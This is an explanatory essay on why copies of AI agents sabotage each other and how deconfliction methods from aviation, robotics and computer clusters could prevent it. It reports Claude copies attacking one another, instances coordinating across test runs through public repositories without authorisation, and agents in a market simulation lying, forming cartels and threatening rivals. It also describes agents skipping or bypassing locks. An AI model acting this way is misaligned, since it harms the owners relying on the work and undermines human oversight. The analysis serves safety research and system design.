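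Anthropic's leading explanation for the worst behaviour of the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, is that they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. The truces fit this explanation, since they tended to follow copies understanding each other's orders. But a copy can also use its understanding of others against them. The Rust copy that planned a tournament used its good understanding of its rivals to choose tests that they would accept and probably lose.

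Mythos 5 also doesn't generally treat other agents as enemies. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which instances of the model used public code repositories, without authorisation, to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Copies of the same model fought over a directory in the maths incident but cooperated across tests that were meant to be separate, so the situation must account for much of the difference. In the maths incident, the other copies used up something each one needed, while in the tests they had something useful to offer.

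Another possibility is that the setup produced the behaviour. A model that shares administrator rights with two other agents, all under irreconcilable orders, might treat the situation as a game or suspect a test. However, Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in deployment, and the maths incident was not staged. Single instances have also taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. When Anthropic edited one of those transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is some evidence against the idea that the model attacks only when it thinks the situation isn't real, although no other copies were involved.

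Suspecting a test could also have made the copies more willing to make peace, since they might have thought people were watching. Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many earlier Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. Anthropic found that reducing this awareness inside the model didn't change its behaviour dramatically, but it checked this in its general alignment tests, not in the migration experiment. The migration experiment was also built around irreconcilable orders, so it can't show how often copies would fight in ordinary work.

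Training may explain why models start out suspicious. Anderson points to Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the migration experiment, but Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, and the agents were real rivals. In the belief calculation, training against adversaries could raise a model's starting estimate of the probability that a stranger is hostile. Removing that training also carries a risk, because a model that trusts strangers is easier to exploit.

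Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The orders gave the copies in the migration experiment a reason to clash, ignorance made the clash look like sabotage, and administrator rights let them act on that impression. How much each contributed is unknown, because Anthropic hasn't published results from experiments that vary any of the three.

### Control conditions that would separate the causes

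The missing comparisons wouldn't be hard to run. Most need only a change to the prompts or the permissions.

| Change to the migration experiment | Cause it tests | Result if that cause is the main one |
|---|---|---|
| All copies use the same language and rewrite different parts, still unaware of each other | Conflicting assignments | Attacks nearly disappear |
| The languages differ, but each copy knows from the start who the others are and what orders they have | Different information | Copies ask the owner to choose, and few attack |
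| The languages differ, and copies know only that the other accounts belong to colleagues | Mistaken identity | Copies keep overwriting each other but stop attacking |
| The original prompt also says that an unfinished migration is acceptable | Narrow pursuit of the task | More copies stop and report the problem |
| A script replaces two of the copies and restores the Python version at intervals, without attacking | Mutual retaliation | The remaining copy obstructs but rarely attacks |
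| The same scenario looks more or less like a test | Artificial setup | Attacks vary with how realistic it looks |

The first two changes are the most important, and researchers should also combine them in one experiment. This gives four versions, with compatible or conflicting orders and with or without knowledge of the other copies. Comparing the four would show whether ignorance and conflicting orders each cause attacks on their own or only in combination. The version with a common language also needs a fair division of the work, or the copies will fight over who rewrites which part.

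Researchers should record the first attack in each run as well as the final outcome. Otherwise a change that makes copies apologise sooner would look the same as one that stops them from attacking. With 120 runs of each version, they could detect a moderate effect, such as a fall from 60 to 45 per cent in the share of runs with an attack. That difference would be about 2.4 standard errors, which would seldom arise by chance.

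All five models in the experiment came from Anthropic, so its results can't show whether other developers' models would fight in the same way, or make peace as often as Mythos 5 did. For comparison, Anderson's August 2026 survey of the subject found only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the Claude Opus 5 card. It was Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete. Testing copies with a shared goal would require the first version in the table. If copies with the same target language, separate parts to rewrite and plenty of computing capacity still attacked each other, but stopped once they knew who the others were, that would show that missing information is enough to cause sabotage, even without conflicting orders.

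## Right-of-way rules in the air and among robots

Several of the fights between copies began with an accident, such as two sessions starting in one directory. Copies that never collide have less reason to suspect each other. Armed forces, airlines and robot designers need to keep friendly parties out of each other's way, and their methods for doing this are called deconfliction. Some methods divide up the space beforehand, and others settle each encounter as it happens.

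### Dividing the sky in advance

Jets, helicopters, drones and artillery shells share the air over a battlefield. NATO's doctrine for airspace control, *AJP-3.3.5*, lists dozens of measures for keeping them apart. Planners can reserve a block of air, such as the circuit where tankers refuel other aircraft, and restrict who else may enter. They can set an altitude that separates helicopters below from faster aircraft above. They can also have some users hold back for a set period so that others can operate more freely, with the restriction ending automatically when the period is over.

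The doctrine calls this procedural control. Under the alternative, positive control, controllers identify each aircraft on radar and direct it by radio. Positive control carries less risk, but it needs a lot of people and equipment, and an enemy can jam it, so procedures remain as a backup. Procedures also help identify aircraft, because one that keeps to a published route is more likely to be friendly. Similarly, copies that each write only to their own directory would be easier for one another to identify.

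Boundaries work only if everyone reads them the same way. In *Coordination Measures*, Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022) write that, despite their long experience with air operations, they had wrongly believed that a restricted zone protected an aircraft circling inside it from other aircraft and from artillery. They found over 160 uses of such measures in American and NATO documents, and the American manuals conflicted with each other. In 2010 a working group cut 168 uses to 97 and agreed that a zone should keep out everyone who hadn't arranged to enter, including anyone firing through it.

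### A boundary in the wrong place

The Gulf War produced a harmful disagreement about the fire support coordination line, a boundary some distance in front of ground troops. Pilots need the ground commander's agreement to attack short of the line, because friendly soldiers may be nearby, but American doctrine in 1991 let them attack beyond it without asking. The line can prevent friendly fire, and after an American aircraft wounded two men in a convoy near the Saudi border that January, the marines' commander moved it several kilometres further into Kuwait.

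General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, also used the line to restrict the army. Army units needed clearance from his headquarters to fire beyond it, which typically took 30 minutes to two hours, according to Laughbaum's study of air and ground firepower. Horner wanted to coordinate all attacks in that area and keep the army's missiles from hitting aircraft. So VII Corps, one of the two US Army corps in the war, treated the line as a restriction on its own fire, Zook found, although doctrine defined it as permissive.

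On 27 February, as the Iraqi army prepared to retreat from Kuwait, both corps moved their lines forward. VII Corps put its line about 80 km ahead of its troops, and then its attack stalled. XVIII Airborne Corps wanted to control its own attack helicopters, so it put its line north of the Euphrates, where it had no ground troops and planned to send none. Short of the line, aircraft could bomb only under the direction of a forward controller, and there were none near the Euphrates. Horner's staff knew of Iraqi columns on a causeway there but could do little about them. They appealed to the overall commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, who moved the XVIII Airborne Corps line back after 15 hours. Laughbaum concludes that much of the Iraqi army escaped because the attacks had lost their coordination.

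The damage here was work left undone, which is harder to notice than a collision. More information alone probably wouldn't have prevented it, because Horner's headquarters knew where the lines were and objected at once. The two services wanted the same result but disagreed about who was in charge beyond the line. In its own report on the war, the army maintained that the line gave the air commander no territory. The argument came up again in Iraq in 2003, according to an army report that StrategyPage reproduces.

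Plans can also become outdated because they take time to make. *FM 3-52*, a US Army manual, shows a notional 72-hour cycle for planning air missions, so a plan may rest on three-day-old information. Roberts and colleagues think a method centred on plans can't fully integrate all airspace users in near real time.

An operator who assigns files to copies in the morning could have a milder version of this problem. If the copy assigned to the database finishes by noon and a fault appears there later, the other copies will follow the plan and leave the fault alone. In the repair example, letting only one copy act was still better than letting both act freely, so an imperfect division of work may be better than none, as long as someone can change it quickly.

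### Two aircraft with the same logic

Airliners also need a rule that works within seconds, in case the controllers' plan fails. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) runs on board the aircraft, independently of controllers. According to a booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance, altitude and closing speed. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time left before they meet, so two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds. When time is short, TCAS first announces "traffic, traffic". It may then issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

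If both aircraft have TCAS II, the version that issues these advisories, the two devices coordinate as follows:

1. Before choosing a direction, each device checks whether it has received a message from the other.
2. If it has, it normally takes the opposite direction.
3. If it hasn't, it chooses a direction from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It then sends a message, repeated every second, that restricts the other device to the opposite direction.
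4. If both devices choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

In most encounters, one device detects the threat slightly before the other. If both detect it at the same time, the address breaks the tie immediately. Leader election with numbered processors works the same way, whereas a random choice might need several attempts.

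In later versions, if the aircraft move so that the first choice no longer works, the device with the lower address can also reverse its advisory, and the other then has to reverse too. This can happen only once per encounter, so the devices can't keep switching back and forth.

TCAS II can also avoid an aircraft that has no TCAS, as long as that aircraft's transponder reports its altitude. An airline that bought the device therefore benefited at once, whereas the army's tank identification system was useless unless both vehicles had it. According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90 percent, although it also causes a few. It depends on pilots responding as its designers expected.

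### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS II collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. One was a Tupolev airliner on its way from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing cargo jet on its way from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the same controller in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

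| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
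| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in because another aircraft is calling |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller could see both aircraft on radar but not the instructions TCAS had given their crews, and TCAS didn't take the controller's orders into account. The visual conflict warning was off for maintenance, which the controller didn't know. Technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone. The second controller on the Zurich night shift was on a break, and a third aircraft needed attention at another desk.

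Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. BFU found that the controller's order, although late, would have been enough if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended.

The orders contradicted each other because their sources had different information. A controller who knew about the climb advisory would have had no reason to send the Tupolev down. The Tupolev's crew received both orders and had to choose between them using flawed instructions. Their operations manual put controllers first, and the international rules left room for pilots' own judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance, which BFU considered clear. BFU also points out that the Tupolev crew's decision ignored the likelihood that the other aircraft had just received the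 opposite advisory. Because the crew disobeyed their climb advisory, both aircraft descended.

TCAS could reverse its advisories only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. The two aircraft never satisfied the conditions during their descent.

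The BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Under the FAA booklet, published several years later, pilots should respond to an advisory immediately, and a controller who learns that a crew is following one must not contradict it.

Engineers also proposed better reversal logic for the software in 2004, and Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports helping to evaluate the change. The result, version 7.1, recognises when two aircraft are chasing each other up or down because one has ignored its advisory. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. This version is now mandatory in European airspace, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts a newer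 system, ACAS X, as an alternative that is fully interoperable with version 7.1. Interoperability matters because aircraft with old and new devices will meet.

### How robots share a dodge

Robots on a warehouse floor may have to avoid each other without exchanging any messages, using only what they can see of each other's position and speed. One way to do this uses velocity obstacles, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller developed in the 1990s. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are discs with radii *r*₁ and *r*₂, at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, moving at velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities *w* = *v*₁ − *v*₂ that would bring them into contact within a time τ:

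VO = {*w* : |*p*₂ − *p*₁ − *tw*| < *r*₁ + *r*₂ for some *t* between 0 and τ}.

The robots are safe for that long if *w* is outside this set.

For example, suppose two robots, each with a radius of 0.5 m, are 10 m apart and heading straight for each other at 1 m/s each. Their relative speed is 2 m/s, and their centres must pass at least 1 m apart. For the robots to just miss each other, their relative velocity has to shift sideways by 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 m/s. Passing on the left would work as well as passing on the right, so suppose both robots have a rule to pass on the right.

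If each robot assumes the other will keep going straight, each will make the whole correction and move to its right at 0.2 m/s. They would then pass about 2 m apart. But when they look again, each sees the other moving aside at 0.2 m/s, which is enough by itself to avoid a collision, so each returns to the straight course it prefers. Because both do this at once, they are back on a collision course. They can repeat this until they are too close to turn.

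The solution, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed, is for each robot to make half the correction. Their best-known version is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. Let *u* be the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the obstacle, and let *n* be the outward direction at the point where it leaves. Robot 1 may choose any velocity *v* for which

(*v* − (*v*₁ + *u*/2)) · *n* ≥ 0,

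and robot 2 any velocity for which

(*v* − (*v*₂ − *u*/2)) · *n* ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that the relative velocity changes by at least the length of *u* in the direction *n*. This is enough to avoid a collision because the obstacle is convex, so it lies entirely on one side of the line through the end of *u* perpendicular to *n*.

In the example, each robot moves to its right at 0.1 m/s, and they just miss each other. When they check again, the relative velocity is on the edge of the obstacle, so *u* is zero. The conditions now prevent either robot from reducing its sideways speed, which stops the oscillation.

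| First correction | Closest distance between centres (at least 1 m needed) |
|---|---|
| Both robots make half the correction | 1.0 m |
| Both make the whole correction | 2.0 m, but both then turn back |
| One makes half and the other keeps straight on | 0.5 m |
| Both make half, but one to its right and the other to its left | 0 m |

A robot can often avoid another that doesn't give way, because each time it recalculates, it makes half of the remaining correction. If it recalculates once a second, it makes five corrections before they meet and clips the other robot by about 3 cm. If it recalculates ten times a second, the remaining error is negligible.

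The case in the last row is worse, because both robots move towards the same side and recalculating doesn't help. People do this when they meet in a corridor, and the two aircraft at Überlingen did it when they both descended. A party that follows a different rule can therefore be more dangerous than one that follows no rule.

A robot can also make the whole correction whenever it meets something that won't cooperate, but it has to know what it is facing. If two ORCA robots mistake each other for uncooperative obstacles, they start to oscillate again. A reply proving that the sender follows the same rule would be useful, even if it revealed nothing else about the sender.

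ORCA prevents collisions but doesn't guarantee that robots reach their destinations. Two robots at a narrow doorway can both stop and wait for each other forever. In a dense crowd, the conditions from all the neighbours may leave a robot with no permitted velocity. A fixed order of priority, like the one set by transponder addresses, would let one of the two robots through the doorway.

### Rules of the road for copies

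Language models also have trouble with traffic. The simulated drivers that blocked the ambulance had learned different national rules, so they are another example of the last row of the table, where both drivers follow a rule but not the same one. On Wang's three-lane track, rolling a die reduced the number of blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agents, but a fixed rule could do better. If agents going clockwise kept to the outer lane and the others kept to the inner one, no two would meet head-on.

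Copies can't see each other's speed and direction, so they would have to announce their intentions, as TCAS does. In the shop, before changing a shared setting, each copy could check for other notices and then post its own, such as "copy 3 is raising the connection limit to 200, leave it alone". If two copies posted at the same moment, the one with the higher number would withdraw. A copy could reverse another's change only once, and after that it would have to ask the owner. The notice should give the exact value, because a vaguer phrase like "adjusting the limit" could cause the kind of mistake that pilots made.

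Every copy needs the same version of this rule. Otherwise two copies may both claim priority, or each may yield in a way the other doesn't expect.

It's harder to say which channel should override the others. In the air, TCAS outranks the controller in the last seconds before a collision because it updates every second and gives both aircraft coordinated instructions. Copies seldom have so little time, so the owner can keep final authority. They can also usually stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do, so the overriding order could be a "pause" sent to every copy involved. Unlike an order to climb or descend, a pause is usually safe to obey even if the sender has seen only part of the situation. But a copy halfway through moving a database, for example, should first reach a point where the data is usable.

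An operator could test such a rule by running the same job with no rule, with the same rule for every copy, and with an outdated version of the rule in one copy's instructions. Comparing the number of reversed changes in each case would show how much the rule helps and how much harm one outdated copy can do.

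## Locks, leases and forced shutdown in computer clusters

Right-of-way rules depend on the parties being able to see or signal to each other, so they don't cover a partner that goes silent. That partner may have stopped, or its messages may not be getting through. Engineers who run computer clusters, groups of machines that work as one, have dealt with this problem for decades. Clusters are probably the oldest case of identical programs acting against each other because they have different information. They are also an unusually clear case, because the machines run the same software for the same owner, so neither conflicting orders nor rivalry can explain why one switches another off.

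### Split brain

Suppose the shop keeps its orders on two servers. Server 1 is active, so it accepts new orders and copies each one to server 2, which is on standby. Each server sends the other a short message, called a heartbeat, every second. If server 2 hears nothing for ten seconds, it takes over. Then the cable between them fails:

1. Both servers keep running, but neither receives the other's heartbeats.
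2. After ten seconds, server 2 treats server 1 as dead and makes itself active.
3. Server 1 treats server 2 as dead and carries on alone.
4. Some customers reach server 1 and others reach server 2. Both servers sell the last coat in stock, and both use the order number 5001.
5. An engineer repairs the cable and finds two lists of orders. Copying either list over the other would delete real orders.

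Engineers call it split brain when two servers in a cluster both act as leader. A longer timeout before replacing an unresponsive leader makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because the other servers can't tell whether the leader has crashed or only lost its connection. Kleppmann (2016), a critique of a popular locking method, describes timeouts as "just a guess that something is wrong".

The usual remedy is fencing, which means making sure the old server can't write any more before the new one takes over. Server 2 can cut server 1 off from the shared disks, or turn off its power by remote control. Engineers call the second method STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". Both methods work even when server 2 can't determine whether server 1 had failed, because server 1 can no longer write in either case.

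Both servers can do this. If only the cable has failed, each may send the other a power-off command, and the shop then loses two working servers.

### GitHub's file servers, December 2012

This happened to the code-sharing site GitHub on 22 December 2012. GitHub kept its users' files on pairs of servers, one active and one on standby. According to GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012), the trouble began in the network switches, which were also paired. During maintenance, technicians stopped a program on one switch to collect diagnostic information. Its partner received nothing from it for five seconds but detected that the link between them was still live, so it treated the first switch as faulty but running and went back to working alone. The network then had to reorganise, which blocked traffic between many servers for about 90 seconds.

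Many file servers missed so many heartbeats from their partners that they treated those partners as dead. They sent power-off commands and tried to take over, but the frozen network blocked some of the commands. When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs tried to run as the active one, and they switched each other off.

Recovery took more than five hours. For each pair, staff had to work out which server had been active before the failure, because that one had the latest files. They could usually tell from the central logs. When they couldn't, they started one server without its file service and read the logs stored on it.

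None of the experiments with AI copies combined compatible orders, out-of-date information and the power to disable one another, but GitHub's servers had all three. The GitHub case shows that different information can be enough to cause an attack. It is weaker evidence about language models, because GitHub's engineers programmed the servers to send a power-off command when another server stopped responding, whereas a copy of a model would usually have to choose that response itself.

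GitHub decided to suspend automatic takeovers before any future change to its network switches. The operator of a group of copies could do the same before planned maintenance, when a copy's silence is much more likely to have a harmless cause.

### Votes, witnesses and delays

A cluster can prevent split brain by requiring a server to win votes from more than half of the machines before it becomes leader. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so there can't be two leaders as long as each machine votes for only one at a time. If a fault divides five machines into groups of three and two, only the group of three can elect a leader.

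With two servers, a majority is both of them, so neither can continue after the cable fails. This prevents split brain, but it also means the shop can't take orders. Adding a third machine as a witness, which votes but stores no orders, solves this. The server that gets the witness's vote has two votes out of three and continues, while the other stops.

The witness also makes the system more reliable. If each machine is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs both servers is down about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.03 per cent for one that needs any two of the three machines. The witness needs its own network connection to each server, or one fault could cut it off from both.

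Staggered delays are a simpler way to stop two servers from shutting each other down. Server 1 sends its power-off command immediately, and server 2 waits ten seconds. If only the cable has failed, server 1 switches server 2 off before server 2 can act. If server 1 has failed, customers wait ten seconds longer. Random delays would work less well. If each server waits a random time of up to ten seconds, and a command needs one second to take effect, both servers will send a command in 19 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9²).

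Delays help only if the power-off commands arrive, so the commands should travel by a different route from the heartbeats. At GitHub, the same network failure stopped both the heartbeats and some of the commands. Each server should also confirm that its partner is off before taking over.

### GitHub's databases, October 2018

A majority vote determines which machine is the leader, but it doesn't protect work that only the old leader has. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a case in which the vote worked as configured but the data still diverged.

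Maintenance work cut off GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. The software that managed GitHub's databases ran at several sites and chose leaders by majority vote. Its nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud service formed a majority, and they made the West Coast databases responsible for accepting changes. But the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that hadn't reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast, so each coast had data that the other lacked.

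By the time engineers were working out how to switch back, the West Coast had nearly 40 minutes of new data. They chose to protect the data even though this kept parts of the site unavailable for longer. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break in the connection. GitHub lost no user data, but its staff had to reconcile some changes by hand.

Google's lock service, Chubby, closes this gap by confirming a change only after a majority of its machines, typically three of five, have received it (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). Any later majority will include at least one machine that has the change. Every write has to wait for that majority, however. Waiting on machines on the opposite coast would have been a serious problem for GitHub, whose applications couldn't cope with a cross-country round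 trip for most database calls. GitHub instead planned to stop its software from moving leadership between regions.

A copy that takes over from one that has stopped responding can have the same problem. If the old copy had moved half the customer records to a new table but hadn't yet recorded this, its replacement may start again from the beginning.

### A lease and a rising number

A lock lets only one party at a time work on something. If the holder crashes, an ordinary lock can block everyone else indefinitely, so engineers often use a lease, which is a lock that expires unless the holder renews it. But a lease can expire while its holder is still working. In the table below, copies A and B both need to edit the shop's file of delivery charges. Each lease comes with a number, called a fencing token, that is higher than the previous lease's, and a copy includes its token with every save.

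| Time | Event | Highest token the storage has received |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Copy A takes a five-minute lease and gets token 33 | 32 |
| 12:01 | A reads the file, then waits for a slow tool | 32 |
| 12:05 | A's lease expires | 32 |
| 12:06 | Copy B takes the lease, gets token 34 and reads the file | 32 |
| 12:08 | B saves its change with token 34 | 34 |
| 12:10 | A's tool finishes, and A tries to save its version with token 33 | 34 |

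The storage records the highest token it has received, *m*, and accepts a save with token *t* only if *t* ≥ *m*. A's token is 33 and *m* is 34, so the storage rejects A's save. Without tokens, A's save would overwrite B's change, even though both copies had properly taken the lease.

A can't solve the problem by checking its lease just before it saves, because it might stall between the check and the save, or the network might delay the save. Kleppmann gives GitHub's 90-second network freeze as an example of such a delay.

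The simple rule would still fail if A's tool finished at 12:07. The storage would not yet have received token 34, so it would accept A's save. B would then overwrite A's change at 12:08, using the file it had read at 12:06. B can prevent this by sending its token when it reads the file, so that the storage has token 34 before A tries to save. The storage can also check with the lock service which token is current, an option that Chubby offers.

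Majority voting doesn't remove the need for tokens if the votes expire. Kleppmann shows this with Redlock, a method in which a program must get a lock from most of five servers:

1. Program 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C.
2. The clock on C jumps forward, so C treats program 1's lock as expired.
3. Program 2 gets the lock from C, D and E.

Both programs now have a majority, because C has granted the lock to each of them. Redlock also doesn't issue a number that increases with each lock granted, which storage could use to reject the older holder. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal. Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in it but kept to the original conclusion.

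AI agents need tokens even more than ordinary programs do, because they often stall for minutes while a model reasons or a test runs, and perhaps for hours while a person considers a request for permission. If the time between taking a lease and saving follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes, a ten-minute lease will expire too early 0.7 per cent of the time (e^−5). The chance that at least one of 100 such leases expires too early is 49 per cent. A longer lease reduces this risk but makes everyone wait longer after a real crash. With tokens, an operator can keep leases fairly short, because an early expiry wastes some work but doesn't damage the file.

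Burrows also describes a grace period in Chubby, 45 seconds by default, during which a program that isn't sure whether it has lost its lease can pause and try to reconnect. It resumes if it reconnects and otherwise treats its locks as lost. A copy could follow the same rule and stop writing as soon as its own status is in doubt, without having to work out whether anyone else is hostile.

### Separate directories for agents

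The most common protection for AI coding agents is the Git worktree, a separate directory with its own files and branch. Git merges the branches later. Developers also divide up the work. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, reports that 11 of 14 developers split tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, measured the effect of giving each agent its own worktree. A manager agent divided each job among several agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, the agents shared a directory and were told to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each had its own worktree. The jobs were writing Python libraries and reproducing the code for research papers. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* ran a similar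 comparison on the libraries with Sonnet 4.6, and added a version with a shared directory in which software blocked any save based on an outdated view.

| Average score (per cent) | Libraries, Geng and Neubig | Papers, Geng and Neubig | Libraries, *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| Shared directory, instructions only | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
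| Separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Shared directory, outdated saves refused | not tested | not tested | 82.5 |

Worktrees helped in one study but not in the other. With only 16 libraries, a single library going from 0 to 80 per cent moves the average by 5 points, so the smaller differences may mean little. The studies agree more about instructions. Telling agents to keep out of each other's files changed the score by −1.7 to +3.0 points compared with using one agent.

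Refusing outdated saves did much better with Sonnet, but the researchers were testing their own system. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it beat worktrees but scored slightly below a single agent on the same average.

That system works much like a fencing token. Each file has a version number that rises with every save, and an agent's save succeeds only if every file the agent has read still has the same version number. Otherwise the software returns the current text and briefly reserves the file for that agent, so two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. Because the number belongs to the file, not the lease, this check also covers the gap at 12:07. The storage would accept A's save and then refuse B's.

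Worktrees separate only files. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents in different worktrees still share databases, network ports and outside services unless somebody separates those too. The two copies in the shop could each have a worktree and still conflict over the connection limit, because they use the same database.

### Task locks and inherited permissions

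Agents also use locks to divide up tasks. In Anthropic's compiler project, each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt". In Claude Code's agent teams, the software locks a file while an agent claims a task from the shared list, so two agents can't claim the same task at once.

Kleppmann distinguishes locks used for efficiency from locks used for correctness. A task lock is for efficiency. If it fails and two copies write the same function in separate directories, some work is wasted. A lock on the customer database is for correctness, because the owner may lose records if it fails. A text file in a folder is good enough as a task lock but too weak to protect the database.

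Agent teams have limited protection against one member harming another. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, new teammates generally start with the lead agent's permission settings, and an operator can change a teammate's settings only once it is running. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so do all its teammates. If the system denies an agent's request, the agent isn't allowed to get around the denial by passing the request to a teammate.

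In Claude Code, the lead can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate may refuse and explain why. Unlike STONITH, this lets a copy say that it is halfway through moving a database. But a copy that has hung can't answer, so somebody must still be able to stop it by force. Claude Code lets the person in charge do this.

### Locks that an agent can ignore

Most locks are advisory, meaning that they stop only programs that check them. Chubby's locks are also advisory, so a program can open a file without holding the lock on it. Burrows explains that Google rejected mandatory locks partly because the locks often protected resources in other services, and enforcing them would have required extensive changes to those services. Administrators also needed to reach locked files to fix problems.

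Advisory locks work well for ordinary programs, because a program written to take the lock before saving does so every time. An agent composes its commands as it goes and can leave out the step of taking the lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents sometimes updated their shared coordination file without taking the lock. When the lock did work, twenty agents got only about as much done as two or three would have. If waiting for the lock caused all of this slowdown, each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

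An agent with administrator rights can also bypass the lock by deleting the lock file, stopping the lock service or giving itself a higher token. It might do this with good intentions, for example because it thinks another copy crashed without releasing the lock, and human administrators do the same. Git has a command for unlocking a worktree by hand, and an agent that can run commands could use it unless its permissions forbid this.

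Claude Code's checks show how hard it is to control an agent by inspecting its commands. According to Anthropic, they block a session in a worktree from editing the main copy of the project with the file-editing tools or running Git commands there. They don't track which files other commands write to, so an ordinary copy command can still overwrite a file in the main project. The permission settings and the sandbox, which restricts what the session's commands can reach, are meant to prevent this.

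The limit on the agent therefore has to be enforced somewhere the agent has no access rights. In the shop, the owner could take the database's administrator password away from both copies and let them change the connection limit only through a small service on another machine, where neither copy has an account. The service would accept a change only with the current token and would alert the owner if the connection limit kept going up and down.

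The same service could fence a copy without killing it by refusing its token. The copy would keep its context and unfinished work, so the owner could issue a new token and let it continue if the decision was a mistake. This is safer than letting copies stop each other's processes, but it protects only resources accessed through the service. Every other shared resource needs a similar gate, and the owner needs an emergency account that no copy can use.

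## Sharing information between copies

A lock or a gate stops two copies from writing at once, but it doesn't give either copy the other's information. If a gate controlled changes to the connection limit, the copies in the shop would take turns, and each would keep requesting a change that reverses the other's. Sharing their information would end the disagreement, and in the two-repair example it helped more than a fixed division of roles. But in that example the shared facts were always complete and up to date, which they often aren't in practice.

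### Maps of friendly forces

Armies share positions so that soldiers don't have to guess who is behind the next hill. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used Blue Force Tracking, named after the colour that marks friendly units on military maps. The Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), a Pentagon study of American and British units, describes how it worked:

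1. A satellite-navigation receiver in each equipped vehicle works out the vehicle's position.
2. A terminal sends the position to a satellite every five minutes, or sooner if the vehicle has moved 800 metres.
3. A control centre combines the reports and sends them back to every equipped vehicle.
4. The crew sees friendly units as icons on a digital map.

American friendly-fire deaths fell by more than half between 1991 and 2003. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* (2004) gives a preliminary figure for 2003 of about 11 per cent of 115 battle deaths, or roughly 13, compared with 35 of 148 in 1991. The enemy also killed fewer Americans in 2003, about 102 compared with 113, so the friendly-fire share didn't shrink because enemy killings rose.

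It's harder to show that the tracker was responsible. The two wars differed in many ways, and the general who commanded the army's V Corps said few vehicles had the equipment. The forces also used as many as nine tracking systems, which often couldn't exchange data. The Office of Force Transformation left friendly fire out of its study, partly because the public data were unreliable. AFCEA's *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force* reports that, according to an official from the tracker's project office, no equipped unit had so far had a friendly-fire incident. But that office supplied the system, and the official gave no figure for how many incidents to expect without it.

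Such a map could prevent mistakes like one in 2003, when a marine air controller called in attack aircraft against a company of marines. The controller believed that no marines were north of the controller's own unit, but an accurate map would have shown that some were.

### Late and partial maps

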